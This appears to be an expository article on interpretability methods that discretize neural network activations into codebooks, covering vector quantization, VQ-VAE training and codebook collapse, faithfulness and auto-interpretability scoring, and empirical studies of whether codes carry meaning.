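# Discretizing neural activations into codebooks for interpretability

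## What it means to discretize a network's activations

Discretizing a neural network's activations means replacing or describing the vectors of real numbers inside it with entries from a finite list. People do this mainly for interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. A language model turns every piece of text into thousands of continuously varying numbers that nobody can read directly, whereas a person can go through a finite list entry by entry. Many of these lists are built with vector quantization, which began as a tool for compressing data, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in its account of one such method. Interpretability methods differ in what the entries stand for, how many entries they use to describe one vector, and whether they change the network.

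### Activations, and why neurons are hard to read

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes probabilities for the next token from the final vector at each position. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as connected by a residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its output to. The residual stream can have tens of thousands of coordinates in large models. An activation is the vector that a layer produces, or that the residual stream holds, for one input position.

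There is little reason to expect the obvious way of reading an activation, one coordinate at a time, to work in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behavior but entirely different coordinates. The coordinates inside an MLP layer, called neurons, do have a special status, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. Some neurons are readable, but many are not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, recounts how researchers who studied single neurons kept finding "polysemantic" ones, which respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

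The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that a space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. To see whether networks use this, they trained very small ones to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

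Superposition makes concepts interfere with each other. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also produces a false signal of strength cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbors. A nonlinear function can filter out one false signal of that size, but not several at once, so superposition is only useful when few concepts are present together. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), there should be far fewer active concepts than neurons, far fewer neurons than concepts, and far fewer concepts than possible patterns of active concepts. How closely large models follow the toy ones is uncertain, and Elhage and colleagues left that question open. If they do, it makes sense to look for units other than neurons, and for more of them than there are neurons.

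### Codebooks and nearest codes

A codebook is a finite, learned list of vectors that stand for activations. Each vector is called a code and has an index number. In its simplest form, vector quantization replaces an activation with the nearest code. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures nearness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the activation and those of the code. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the codebook has three codes.

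| Code | Vector | Squared distance from (3, 1) | Cosine similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 16 + 1 = 17 | −0.95 |

Code 1 is nearest, so (2, 2) replaces (3, 1), with a squared error of 2. Anyone who has the codebook can tell from the index "1" alone which vector the network receives. The replacement discards the difference between the two vectors, (1, −1).

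The last column shows that which code is nearest depends on the measure. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) chooses codes by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. By that measure, code 2 is nearest because it points in the same direction as the activation, even though its squared error is 10. Because cosine similarity doesn't limit the codes' lengths, the codes tended to grow during training, so the researchers added a penalty on the squared error to limit this growth.

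A simple way to find the codes is k-means clustering. It starts from an initial guess at the codes, then alternates between assigning every activation to its nearest code and moving every code to the average of the activations assigned to it. Suppose code 1 is at (2, 2) and has four activations, (3, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 6). Their squared distances from the code add up to 20. Their average is (2, 3), and moving the code there reduces the total to 16. Neither step can increase the total, so the procedure settles, though not necessarily on the best possible codebook. (The k in "k-means" is the number of clusters. Everywhere else in this subject, k is the number of codes or features active for one activation.) K-means is both an alternative to more elaborate methods and a part of some of them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), for example,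 uses k-means cluster centers as the starting point for a codebook that further training then adjusts.

### One code, several codes, or directions with strengths

A method can describe an activation as a single code, an unweighted sum of several codes, or a sum of directions with continuous strengths, such as 0.52 of one direction plus 3.1 of another. Tamkin and colleagues use an unweighted sum, replacing an activation with the sum of its k most similar codes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rebuild an activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary, use continuous strengths. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its strength.

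The difference between one code and a sum is easiest to see by counting. Imagine that an activation records ten independent yes-or-no attributes of a text: whether it is in English, whether it is a question, whether it mentions a person, and so on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A scheme with one code per activation needs 1,024 codes to cover them all, and "is a question" corresponds to no code in particular. It is spread over 512 of them. An additive scheme needs ten directions, one for each attribute, and an eleventh attribute adds one more direction where the one-code scheme has to double its list. (If the number of active codes is fixed, as it is in the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, the additive scheme needs something for the "no" answers too: twenty codes, of which ten are active at a time.)

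Fewer codes can be enough when attributes are not independent. If only thirty of the 1,024 combinations ever occur, thirty codes are enough, and each represents a whole situation, which may be what a reader wants. The choice between the two schemes therefore depends partly on how one expects the network to organize what it stores.

A sum of concepts doesn't record how the concepts are arranged. Zhang and McCoy (2026) illustrate this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* with the sequence 2, 1, 7, which has the same sum as 2, 7, 1 if each number is a concept. One fix is to treat each pairing of a number with a position as a separate concept. Their experiments used sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of twenty, which would require a manageable 120 concepts. A scheme with one code per sequence would need 20⁶, or 64 million. Having a separate concept for every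 word in every grammatical slot of a natural language looks hopeless, and they propose representing the pairing itself as an operation on vectors.

Continuous strengths allow a closer fit than on-or-off codes, but they are harder to interpret. Zhang and McCoy built an SAE for the embedding model ModernBERT from units fitted as either present or absent. It explained 93 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary trained SAE, and they suggest that the missing gradation may be the reason. Tamkin and colleagues ask how to interpret a strength of 0.52, which could mean that the concept is weakly present in the text or that the network is unsure whether it is present. A single direction can even carry different information at low, medium and high strengths. An on-or-off code avoids these ambiguities, but it has to express degrees indirectly, for instance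 by using different codes for different levels of the same thing.

The case for discrete codes rests on several hoped-for practical advantages, most of which Tamkin and colleagues describe. Codes can be counted, so one can tally how often each occurs or raise an alert when a particular one appears. Each code is either on or off, so there is no need to choose a threshold for when it counts as active. To find out what a code does, one can retrieve the passages where it was active. If these are full of candles, matches and lighters, one might guess that the code has to do with fire. One can also replace one code with another and watch what the network does, without first trying out a range of strengths. However, discretization does not guarantee that a code will stand for only one thing.

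### Frozen activations and retrained networks

Most of the methods leave the model's weights unchanged. An analyst runs a trained model over a large body of text, records the activations at some layer, and fits a codebook or dictionary to them. The result describes the model that people actually use, but because it is fitted after training, it may miss something the model uses in its computation.

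The alternative is to build a bottleneck into the network that lets information through only as codes, and to retrain the network to work with it. As Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, this means interpreting a new network, often one slightly worse than the original. Training needs the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the discrete choice of a code. Training can also fail through codebook collapse, in which a few codes receive nearly all the assignments.

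One of their comparisons shows how much the retraining matters. A 24-layer language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token correctly 50.5 percent of the time. With codebooks on its attention heads, its accuracy was 46.2 percent when the whole network was retrained, but 28.4 percent when the model was frozen and the codebooks were trained only to reproduce its activations. Codebooks of this kind evidently preserve far more of a network's accuracy when the network can adapt to them, so results from the two approaches are not interchangeable.

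### Three tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well codes or features capture what the network itself uses to compute. Researchers test it in three main ways, and the results may differ.

Reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and the version rebuilt from codes or features. In the worked example its square was 2. Because raw distances depend on the scale of the activations, a common form is explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines as

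R² = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / Var(a),

where a is the activation, â the rebuilt version and Var(a) the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and a codebook with a single code, placed at the mean, scores 0. A high score shows that little has been lost. It does not show that the units are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments on synthetic data, where the true underlying directions are known. Three of four SAE designs explained 71 percent of the variance and recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those directions. *Open Problems* describes the limiting case, a dictionary so large that it has an entry for every data point. Its error is tiny and it explains nothing.

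Reconstruction error also weights every part of an activation equally, whether or not later layers use it. The second test, substitution, accounts for this. The analyst replaces the original activation in the running model with the rebuilt one and measures how much the prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token; if p drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss at that token rises by 0.22. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses this rise as its primary measure of performance. A retrained network has no original activation to restore, so the analyst instead compares its loss with that of the network it came from.

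Replacing a network's activations with imperfect reconstructions can leave its output almost unchanged. Zhang and McCoy approximated the internal states of small networks that copy or reverse sequences. Their approximations explained 94 percent of the variance on average, but the networks still gave the correct output 99.97 percent of the time, so the missing 6 percent hardly mattered for the task. Reconstruction errors do more damage in large language models. *Open Problems* cites an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A small rise in loss is good evidence that the rebuilt activations carry what later layers need, but it is not evidence about any single code. The dictionary with one entry per data point would pass this test too. The test also doesn't show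 whether a reader can see the information that gets through. Quirke and colleagues worry that SAEs may store uninterpretable information in the exact strengths of their features, where a reader who only notes which features are active would miss it.

The third test examines individual codes. The analyst removes a code's direction from an activation by projection, which leaves only the part at right angles to the code, and measures the change in the output. For the activation (3, 1) and code 1, the part along the code is (2, 2), so (1, −1) remains. Yu and colleagues run this test on text classifiers and record how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. A large change shows that something along that direction affects the output. The analyst still can't tell what it is, because a code computed as the average of many activations also contains whatever all activations have in common,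 and the projection removes that as well. A small change is even weaker evidence, since other directions may carry the same information. The sizes of changes are also hard to compare across models. On one set of news articles, removing the directions that their method found changed confidence by 0.73 in RoBERTa and by 0.03 in Llama 2.

### Scoring what a code means

None of these tests measures whether a person can understand the units. There are thousands or millions of units, too many to check by hand, so researchers have one language model describe each unit and another grade the description. In the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the first model is given 40 passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. The second is given the description and a new mixture of passages,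 and has to identify where the feature is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well it does this. In detection, the second model classifies whole passages, while in "fuzzing" it judges whether the tokens marked within a passage are the ones where the feature is active. In simulation, an older version, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the predictions are correlated with the real values.

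For yes-or-no judgments the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It misleads when a feature is rare. If a feature is active in one passage out of a thousand, a judge that always answers "no" is right 99.9 percent of the time. Quirke and colleagues therefore report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

A judge that always answers "no" gets an F1 of 0. Their tests use 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each feature. A judge that finds 40 of the active passages and wrongly accepts 5 of the inactive ones scores 80 / (80 + 5 + 10) = 0.84. One that always answers "yes" scores 0.67, so an F1 near that level on a balanced test may mean that the description is useless. Accuracy can also mislead. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark, tests each feature on ten random passages and four chosen for high activation,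 so a judge that always answered "no" could reach 71 percent.

The scores are also less stable than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording, and found that together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7 percent. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a more basic problem in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.98, against 0.84 for the language-model judges. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from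 the site's code.) The judges do not seem to have used this shortcut, though very few test items could have shown whether they did. A gap of a few points between two methods measured in different papers is probably weak evidence that one is better.

Even a reliable score would measure only how well we can describe when a unit is active, not its effect on the model. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Quirke and colleagues looked for a link between features' scores and their importance to the model by sorting features into groups by score, deleting one group at a time and measuring the rise in loss. Nearly all the groups mattered about equally, but two with very high scores mattered more.

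## Vector-quantized autoencoders: unused codes and codes without clear meaning

Most neural networks with a learned codebook build on the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The inventors of the VQ-VAE wanted to compress and generate images, speech and video, but interpretability researchers later borrowed its training method and inherited two problems. Many codes can end up unused, and the codes in use need not stand for anything a person would recognize.

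### How a VQ-VAE works

An encoder network turns the input x into one or more vectors z. A lookup then replaces each z with the nearest code c in the codebook, and a decoder network produces a reconstruction x̂ from the codes alone. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues encoded each 128 × 128 pixel image as a 32 × 32 grid of vectors and used a codebook of 512 codes. The index of a code takes 9 bits, so each image shrank from 393,216 bits to 9,216. The reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. In a separate test on small photographs, the model used 4.67 bits per color value to describe an image, only slightly more than the 4.51 bits used by a comparable autoencoder with continuous vectors.

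The lookup is an obstacle to training. Training adjusts a network's weights by following gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the gradient through the lookup is zero almost everywhere, and the encoder would learn nothing from the decoder's mistakes. The straight-through estimator gets around this by treating the lookup as if it had passed z along unchanged. In formulas, the decoder receives

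z + sg(c − z),

where sg ("stop-gradient") leaves a value as it is but makes it count as a constant when the program computes gradients. The expression equals c, yet its derivative with respect to z is 1. Suppose z is (3, 1) and the nearest code is (2, 2). If the decoder's error would fall fastest with an input moved in the direction (0.4, −0.1), training pushes z in that direction, even though the decoder never received z.

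This device leaves the codes themselves without any gradient from the reconstruction, so the loss needs further terms. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, write it as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg(z) − c‖² + β‖z − sg(c)‖².

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the encoder and the decoder. The second, the codebook term, moves the selected code toward the encoder's output. With a step size of 0.1, it would move the code in the example from (2, 2) to (2.2, 1.8). The third term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output toward the code. Without it, the outputs could grow faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and got similar results with values from 0.1 to 2.

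### Why codes go unused

Each encoder output updates only the code it selects. If the encoder were fixed, this would be a version of k-means clustering that processes a little data at a time. But the encoder changes at every step, and *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this drift is the fundamental cause of codebook collapse.

A one-dimensional example shows how a code becomes unused. Suppose the encoder's outputs form two equally large clusters, at 0 and 4, with a code at the center of each. An update to the encoder then shifts all outputs by 5, moving the clusters to 5 and 9. The code at 4 is now the nearest to both, so it moves to their average, 7. The code at 0 is no longer the nearest code to any output, so it gets no update and stays at 0 as a dead code. Both clusters now share the code at 7, which is 2 away from each, so the squared error rises from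 0 to 4.

Collapse also reinforces itself. In *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that the codebook term pulls the selected codes toward the encoder's outputs, while the commitment loss pulls the outputs toward those same codes. Codes used early therefore match the outputs increasingly well, while the rest stay behind. They call this "disjoint" optimization and consider it the root cause of collapse. This is compatible with the drift explanation, because drift is harmful when most codes stay still while the encoder moves.

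Some evidence supports drift as a cause of unused codes. Lu and colleagues found that larger training batches, which update more codes at each step, gave better reconstructions, though batch size also affects training in other ways. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* describes an encoder that mixes each language-model activation with a transformed copy of itself. The researchers capped the transformed share at one half because codebook use fell when the transformed copy could fully replace the original. Apart from drift, codes that start far from all the data may never be selected.

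### Measuring codebook use

The simplest measure is utilization, the share of codes that are selected at least once. It ignores how often each code occurs. Codebook perplexity takes this into account. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, define it as

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of assignments that go to code i. The result is an effective number of codes. If four codes each take a quarter of the assignments, H is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 bits and the perplexity is about 3.4. If one code takes 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the perplexity is only 1.18, although utilization is still 100 percent.

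*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) recommends reporting both the share of codes in use and the perplexity, because neither determines the other. With ten codes, a perplexity of 2 could mean that two codes split the assignments equally and eight are unused, or that all ten are in use and one takes about 86.5 percent of the assignments.

Huh and colleagues note that high perplexity on a task that needs few codes indicates redundancy, so it is not a goal in itself. In their image-classification experiments with a ResNet18 network, one repair gave a perplexity of 335 and an accuracy of 68.1 percent, while another gave a lower perplexity, 300, and a higher accuracy, 70.4 percent. Utilization figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Fifty and colleagues count the codes used in each batch of data, whereas *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues,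 2023) counts those used at least once over a whole validation set, which is an easier standard to meet.

### Better starts, restarts and sampling

One common change is to replace the codebook term with moving averages. For each code, training keeps a running count N of assignments and a running sum m of the outputs assigned to it. After a batch in which n outputs select the code, the updates are

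N ← γN + (1 − γ)n,
m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of those n outputs),
c = m / N,

with γ typically 0.99. This makes each code a slowly changing average of its recent assignments. It does not revive a dead code: when n is zero, N and m shrink by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. Huh and colleagues show that moving averages amount to ordinary gradient steps on the codebook term, so they cannot be expected to remove the cause of collapse.

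Other repairs act on the codes directly. Huh and colleagues compared several of them in a ResNet18 that had a codebook of 1,024 codes and was trained to sort images into 100 classes. For each repair, they initialized the codes with either k-means cluster centers or random vectors.

| Repair | Codes active, k-means start | Accuracy | Codes active, random start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 67.0% | 6.8% | 59.3% |
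| Sampling among codes | 87.8% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
| K-means repeated every epoch | 99.2% | 63.7% | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| Replacing unused codes | 99.8% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 68.6% |

Initializing the codes with k-means made the largest difference to the network trained without repairs. This takes one round of clustering, but it protects only the beginning of training, since the encoder can still drift away from the codes later. Repeating k-means after every pass through the data kept nearly all codes active, but in networks that also started with k-means, it led to lower accuracy than no repair. Each repetition changes every code at once, and the rest of the network can't readjust late in training, when the steps are small.

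Replacing only the dead codes avoids this problem. Huh and colleagues moved any code unused for 20 training steps to the position of a randomly chosen encoder output. The method needs tuning, and it doesn't address why codes go unused, so they may have to be replaced repeatedly. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that a similar method, which resets dead codes to an average of recent outputs, lowered reconstruction error and raised perplexity. Using more codes and shortening them from 64 coordinates to 16 helped further. However, Zhu and colleagues warn that cutting codes to about 8 coordinates limits what the network can represent, and makes it worse than a plain VQ-VAE when the codebook is small.

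Sampling during training gives codes other than the nearest a chance of being selected. The probability of choosing code j is proportional to exp(−dⱼ/τ), where dⱼ is its distance from the encoder's output and τ is a "temperature." For three codes at squared distances of 2, 10 and 17, the probabilities are about 86, 12 and 2 percent when τ = 4. When τ = 1, a code other than the nearest is selected only about once in 3,000 times. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* samples from only the five nearest codes. One version of sampling that Huh and colleagues tested needed four times as much memory as the other methods. Codes that sampling keeps active in training may also fall out of use afterward, when the network always chooses the nearest code. Zhu and colleagues give the image generator DALL-E as an example.

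### A fixed grid instead of learned codes

Mentzer and colleagues remove the learned codebook. In finite scalar quantization, the encoder produces a short vector, usually with fewer than ten coordinates. The method squeezes each coordinate into a fixed range and rounds it to one of L values. With three coordinates and L = 3 values (−1, 0 and 1), there are 3³ = 27 possible codes. For example, an encoder output of (0.2, −1.5, 0.9) becomes (0.20, −0.91, 0.72) after squeezing with the tanh function, and (0, −1, 1) after rounding. Training still uses the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step, but it no longer needs the codebook and commitment loss terms.

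Because the grid is fixed, its codes cannot lag behind changes in the encoder's outputs, and training encourages the encoder to spread those outputs over the whole grid. In an image generator with about a thousand codes, the grid used 100 percent of its codes, against 81 percent for ordinary vector quantization, with almost identical image quality. Across several tasks, the grid scored 0.5 to 3 percent worse than ordinary vector quantization. Ordinary vector quantization was competitive when the codebook was small but did worse than the grid when it was large.

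The grid has a drawback for interpretability that these measurements don't capture. A learned code is an average of the activations assigned to it, so its position describes them. Grid points are fixed before training, and only the encoder and decoder determine what they represent. The method is therefore of little use without an encoder that can adapt to the grid.

### Changing the gradient or moving all codes together

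The straight-through estimator gives the same reconstruction gradient to every output that selects a given code, wherever the output lies in the code's region. Fifty and colleagues' "rotation trick" makes the gradient depend on the output's position. It rewrites the lookup as a rotation and a rescaling that turn the output z into the code c, and holds both constant when computing gradients. For example, turning z = (3, 1) into c = (2, 2) takes a rotation of about 27 degrees and a rescaling by 0.89. In the backward pass, the gradient is rotated by the same angle in the opposite direction and also scaled by 0.89. Outputs at different angles from the code therefore receive different updates, and some near the edge move into regions whose codes were unused.

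In image autoencoders trained with additional losses for realism, this raised utilization from 2 to 27 percent in one setting, from 15 to 86 percent in another, and from 27 to 99 percent in a third. Other settings gained less. In one, utilization rose only from 0.3 to 2.2 percent, and in another, where all codes were already in use, it fell to 97 percent. The trick can also make results worse when codes are very close to zero, where the angle between an output and its code can be large. When Fifty and colleagues computed a more exact gradient, at the encoder's actual output, image quality was worse than with the straight-through estimator in most comparisons. They suspect that this trains the encoder as if there were no codebook, while the decoder still has to use one.

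A second group of methods lets every update move the entire codebook. Huh and colleagues gave all codes a shared, adjustable mean and scale. In the image classifier AlexNet, this raised perplexity from 11 to 648 and accuracy from 47.2 to 55.7 percent. SimVQ, by Zhu and colleagues, freezes a set of random vectors C and multiplies them by a learned matrix W, so that the codes are the rows of CW. A change in W rotates and stretches the whole codebook, including unselected codes. Freezing C is essential. In a small demonstration with both C and W trainable, the selected vectors in C adapted individually, W hardly changed, and most codes again did not move.

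*Group-Wise Optimization for Self-Extensible Codebooks in Vector Quantized Models* (2025) compares SimVQ with ordinary vector quantization on small image-reconstruction tasks. SimVQ used all its codes in the second pass through the data, while the ordinary method stayed below 90 percent. But the researchers infer that SimVQ's codes were individually less well placed, because each update for one code disturbs all the others. As a compromise, they divide the codebook into groups and transform each group separately.

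Lu and colleagues propose two further methods. NS-VQ also moves unselected codes toward each encoder output, by an amount that decreases with distance. TransVQ passes the entire codebook through a small transformer, which can rearrange it more flexibly than a single matrix can. They tested both methods on 30,000 photographs of faces. The table gives their results for codebooks of 8,912 codes. Image error is rFID, a distance between the statistics of the original and rebuilt images, so lower is better.

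| Method | Use, 3 coordinates | Image error | Use, 64 coordinates | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC (normalized codes) | 34% | 17.57 | 0% (rounded) | 26.00 |
| VQGAN-EMA (moving averages) | 100% | 17.93 | 100% | 19.39 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 21.69 | 100% | 14.37 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 16.89 | 100% | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 100% | 17.35 | 100% | 13.70 |

The three methods that move unselected codes did best with 64 coordinates. With 3 coordinates, however, SimVQ used every code and still had a larger error than VQGAN-FC, which used a third of them. Using every code evidently doesn't guarantee good codes. The new methods also have drawbacks. NS-VQ has a distance setting that must shrink during training, and TransVQ needs extra computation.

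*Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026) assigns codes to whole channels of an image representation instead of to positions. It reports much higher codebook utilization than conventional vector quantization, which quickly collapsed to a few outlying codes. Each code describes a pattern across the image, so it can't be interpreted at a particular position. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still describes collapse as a longstanding challenge that can be particularly pronounced in large codebooks.

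Lu and colleagues also ask why one shouldn't train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it, and then find the codes with k-means. They know of no study that explains what is gained by learning the codes along with the encoder. The question matters for interpretability because an analyst may also start from frozen activations. With no encoder to train, codes can't fall out of use through drift, and most of these repairs are unnecessary. The repairs matter when the network itself has to learn to work with the codebook, as in a language model retrained to compute through codes.

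### Early evidence that codes can have meaning

None of these repairs is designed to make codes understandable, but van den Oord and colleagues found one encouraging case. They trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on recorded speech, using 25 codes per second and no information about language. They then matched each code to the phoneme, or speech sound, that most often occurred with it. This identified the correct phoneme out of 41 possibilities 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for always guessing the most common phoneme. They add that a code's meaning might depend on the codes before it, in which case matching codes one at a time understates the information they carry.

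Still, half of the cases were wrong, and speech may be unusually favorable to codes with clear meaning. Each code covered 40 milliseconds, a time scale on which phonemes are a natural unit. The decoder also received the speaker's identity, so the codes did not have to represent the voice.

### Eaton and colleagues' test in a game

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested whether codes become meaningful on their own. They studied IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change. IRIS encodes each view as a combination of codes from a codebook of 512, and a transformer predicts the next codes. The environment was Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game in which the player gathers resources in a landscape of grass, water, stone and other materials.

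After training the agent, the researchers collected 127,434 transitions over 714 episodes of play. They used Grad-CAM, which uses a network's activations and gradients to compute which regions of an image matter most. They applied it at the decoder's input to one code at a time, masking the others, to get a heatmap for each code in each view. They discarded the roughly 90 percent of heatmaps that were zero everywhere, which left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 of the codes.

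Next they cropped the regions that the heatmaps highlighted and compared them using ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which turned each crop into a vector. A code's consistency score was the average cosine similarity between the vectors of its crops and their mean. If a code always stood for water, for example, its crops should resemble one another more than randomly chosen crops do.

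Most codes scored barely higher than random crops. The researchers looked through the images and found a handful of codes that mostly corresponded to one thing, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the player's inventory, though even these had exceptions. Among the ten highest-scoring codes with at least 500 crops, only a few formed tight clusters, and some formed several clusters, which suggests several meanings.

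Eaton and colleagues attribute the result to training, which requires the decoder to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes but doesn't favor putting one object into one code. The encoder also has so many layers that each vector can contain information from the entire image, so a code at one position may reflect what is elsewhere. This is a convincing reason not to expect one object per code, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. That would require comparing encoders whose vectors draw on more or less of the image.

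### How far the test can be trusted

The measurement method may account for part of the result. ResNet50 was trained on photographs, which look very different from small crops of blocky game graphics, so it might place two pictures of the same object far apart or treat different tiles as nearly identical. Crafter tracks what occupies each tile, so its records could have provided labels without an image classifier. Scoring crops known to show the same object would at least have shown how high a perfectly consistent code can score.

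Grad-CAM is a second weak point. It returns nothing in nine cases out of ten, which leaves most of the codes' activity unexplained, and the remaining tenth may not be typical. The heatmaps also arguably show what the decoder does with a code, because Eaton and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at the decoder's input. They interpret the heatmaps as showing which regions led to the code's selection, but the encoder makes that selection. They also observed that the heatmaps for a given code tended to highlight the same part of the screen. A code that describes a location or the layout of a scene could be consistent and still fail a test that compares only the contents of crops.

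One of the flaws raises the scores of rare codes, because each crop is included in the mean it is compared with. For vectors of equal length, the expected score is √(r + (1 − r)/n), where n is the number of crops and r is the average similarity between two of them. With r = 0.25, a code with 100 crops scores 0.51 and a code with 4 crops scores 0.66. A code with a single crop always scores 1. Some of the codes that appeared most consistent may simply have had few crops.

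Codes might also have meaning only in combination if the network spreads each object over several of them. Eaton and colleagues looked for pairs of codes that often occurred together. The most frequent pair had a co-occurrence rate of about 18 percent, measured as the number of joint appearances divided by the average number of appearances of the two codes. The crops were extremely consistent for the two pairs they examined most closely. But one of these pairs occurred together in only one episode, where successive views look much alike, and each pair appeared in only about 0.1 percent of all views. They conclude that finding enough readable combinations would take arduous analysis. They did not examine larger groups of codes or how codes were arranged on the screen.

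The study covers one agent in one game, which is enough to show that vector quantization does not guarantee interpretable codes, but not enough to estimate how often it produces them.

### Later evidence from images and text

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, searched for meaningful combinations of codes in image generators. They trained a classifier to recognize what an image shows from its codes alone, then used its gradients to find the codes that mattered most for each of 1,000 classes. To check the selection, they covered the corresponding parts of generated images and tested other classifiers on them. Covering about 42 positions per image lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 46.6 percentage points. When they chose codes by frequency alone, they covered about 64 positions and accuracy fell by 41.9 points. With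 a different classifier, the gradient-based selection lowered accuracy by only 9.5 points and the frequency-based selection by 7.3.

Groups of codes thus carry information about objects, and a search guided by a classifier finds this information somewhat more efficiently than counting does. These results are compatible with the findings in Crafter, since each class was described by a set of up to 100 codes. They don't show that a person could interpret one code, or even the whole set, without the classifier.

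Such sets of codes can still be useful. Yang and colleagues identified codes associated with pictures of white doctors and of Black doctors in the image generator DALL-E mini. When they asked for "a doctor in the hospital" without mentioning race, the codes associated with white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image on average, compared with 2.32 times for those associated with Black doctors. Because the codes are discrete, this bias was easy to measure by counting.

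Another response is to give codes meanings from the start. *SweetTok* (2024), which describes a codebook method for video, notes that ordinary VQ-VAE codes have no word-like meanings and lists several systems that tie image codes to a language model's vocabulary. One of them uses the frozen word vectors of the language model BERT as its codebook. Eaton and colleagues similarly recommend aligning codes with concepts as well as making them discrete. A code tied to a word still needs testing, because the network might use it for something else.

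The strongest evidence that codes can have clear meanings comes from text. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* applies a VQ-VAE to the activations of language models that classify movie reviews, online comments and news articles. For each code, the researchers measured the share of its words that came from texts of its most common class. This share averaged 60 to 76 percent in the two-class tasks, where chance is 50 percent, and 35 to 47 percent in the four-class news task, where chance is 25 percent. The same word could also receive different codes in different contexts. "Entertainment" in a negative review received a code that was 91 percent negative, while in a positive review it received one that was 97 percent positive.

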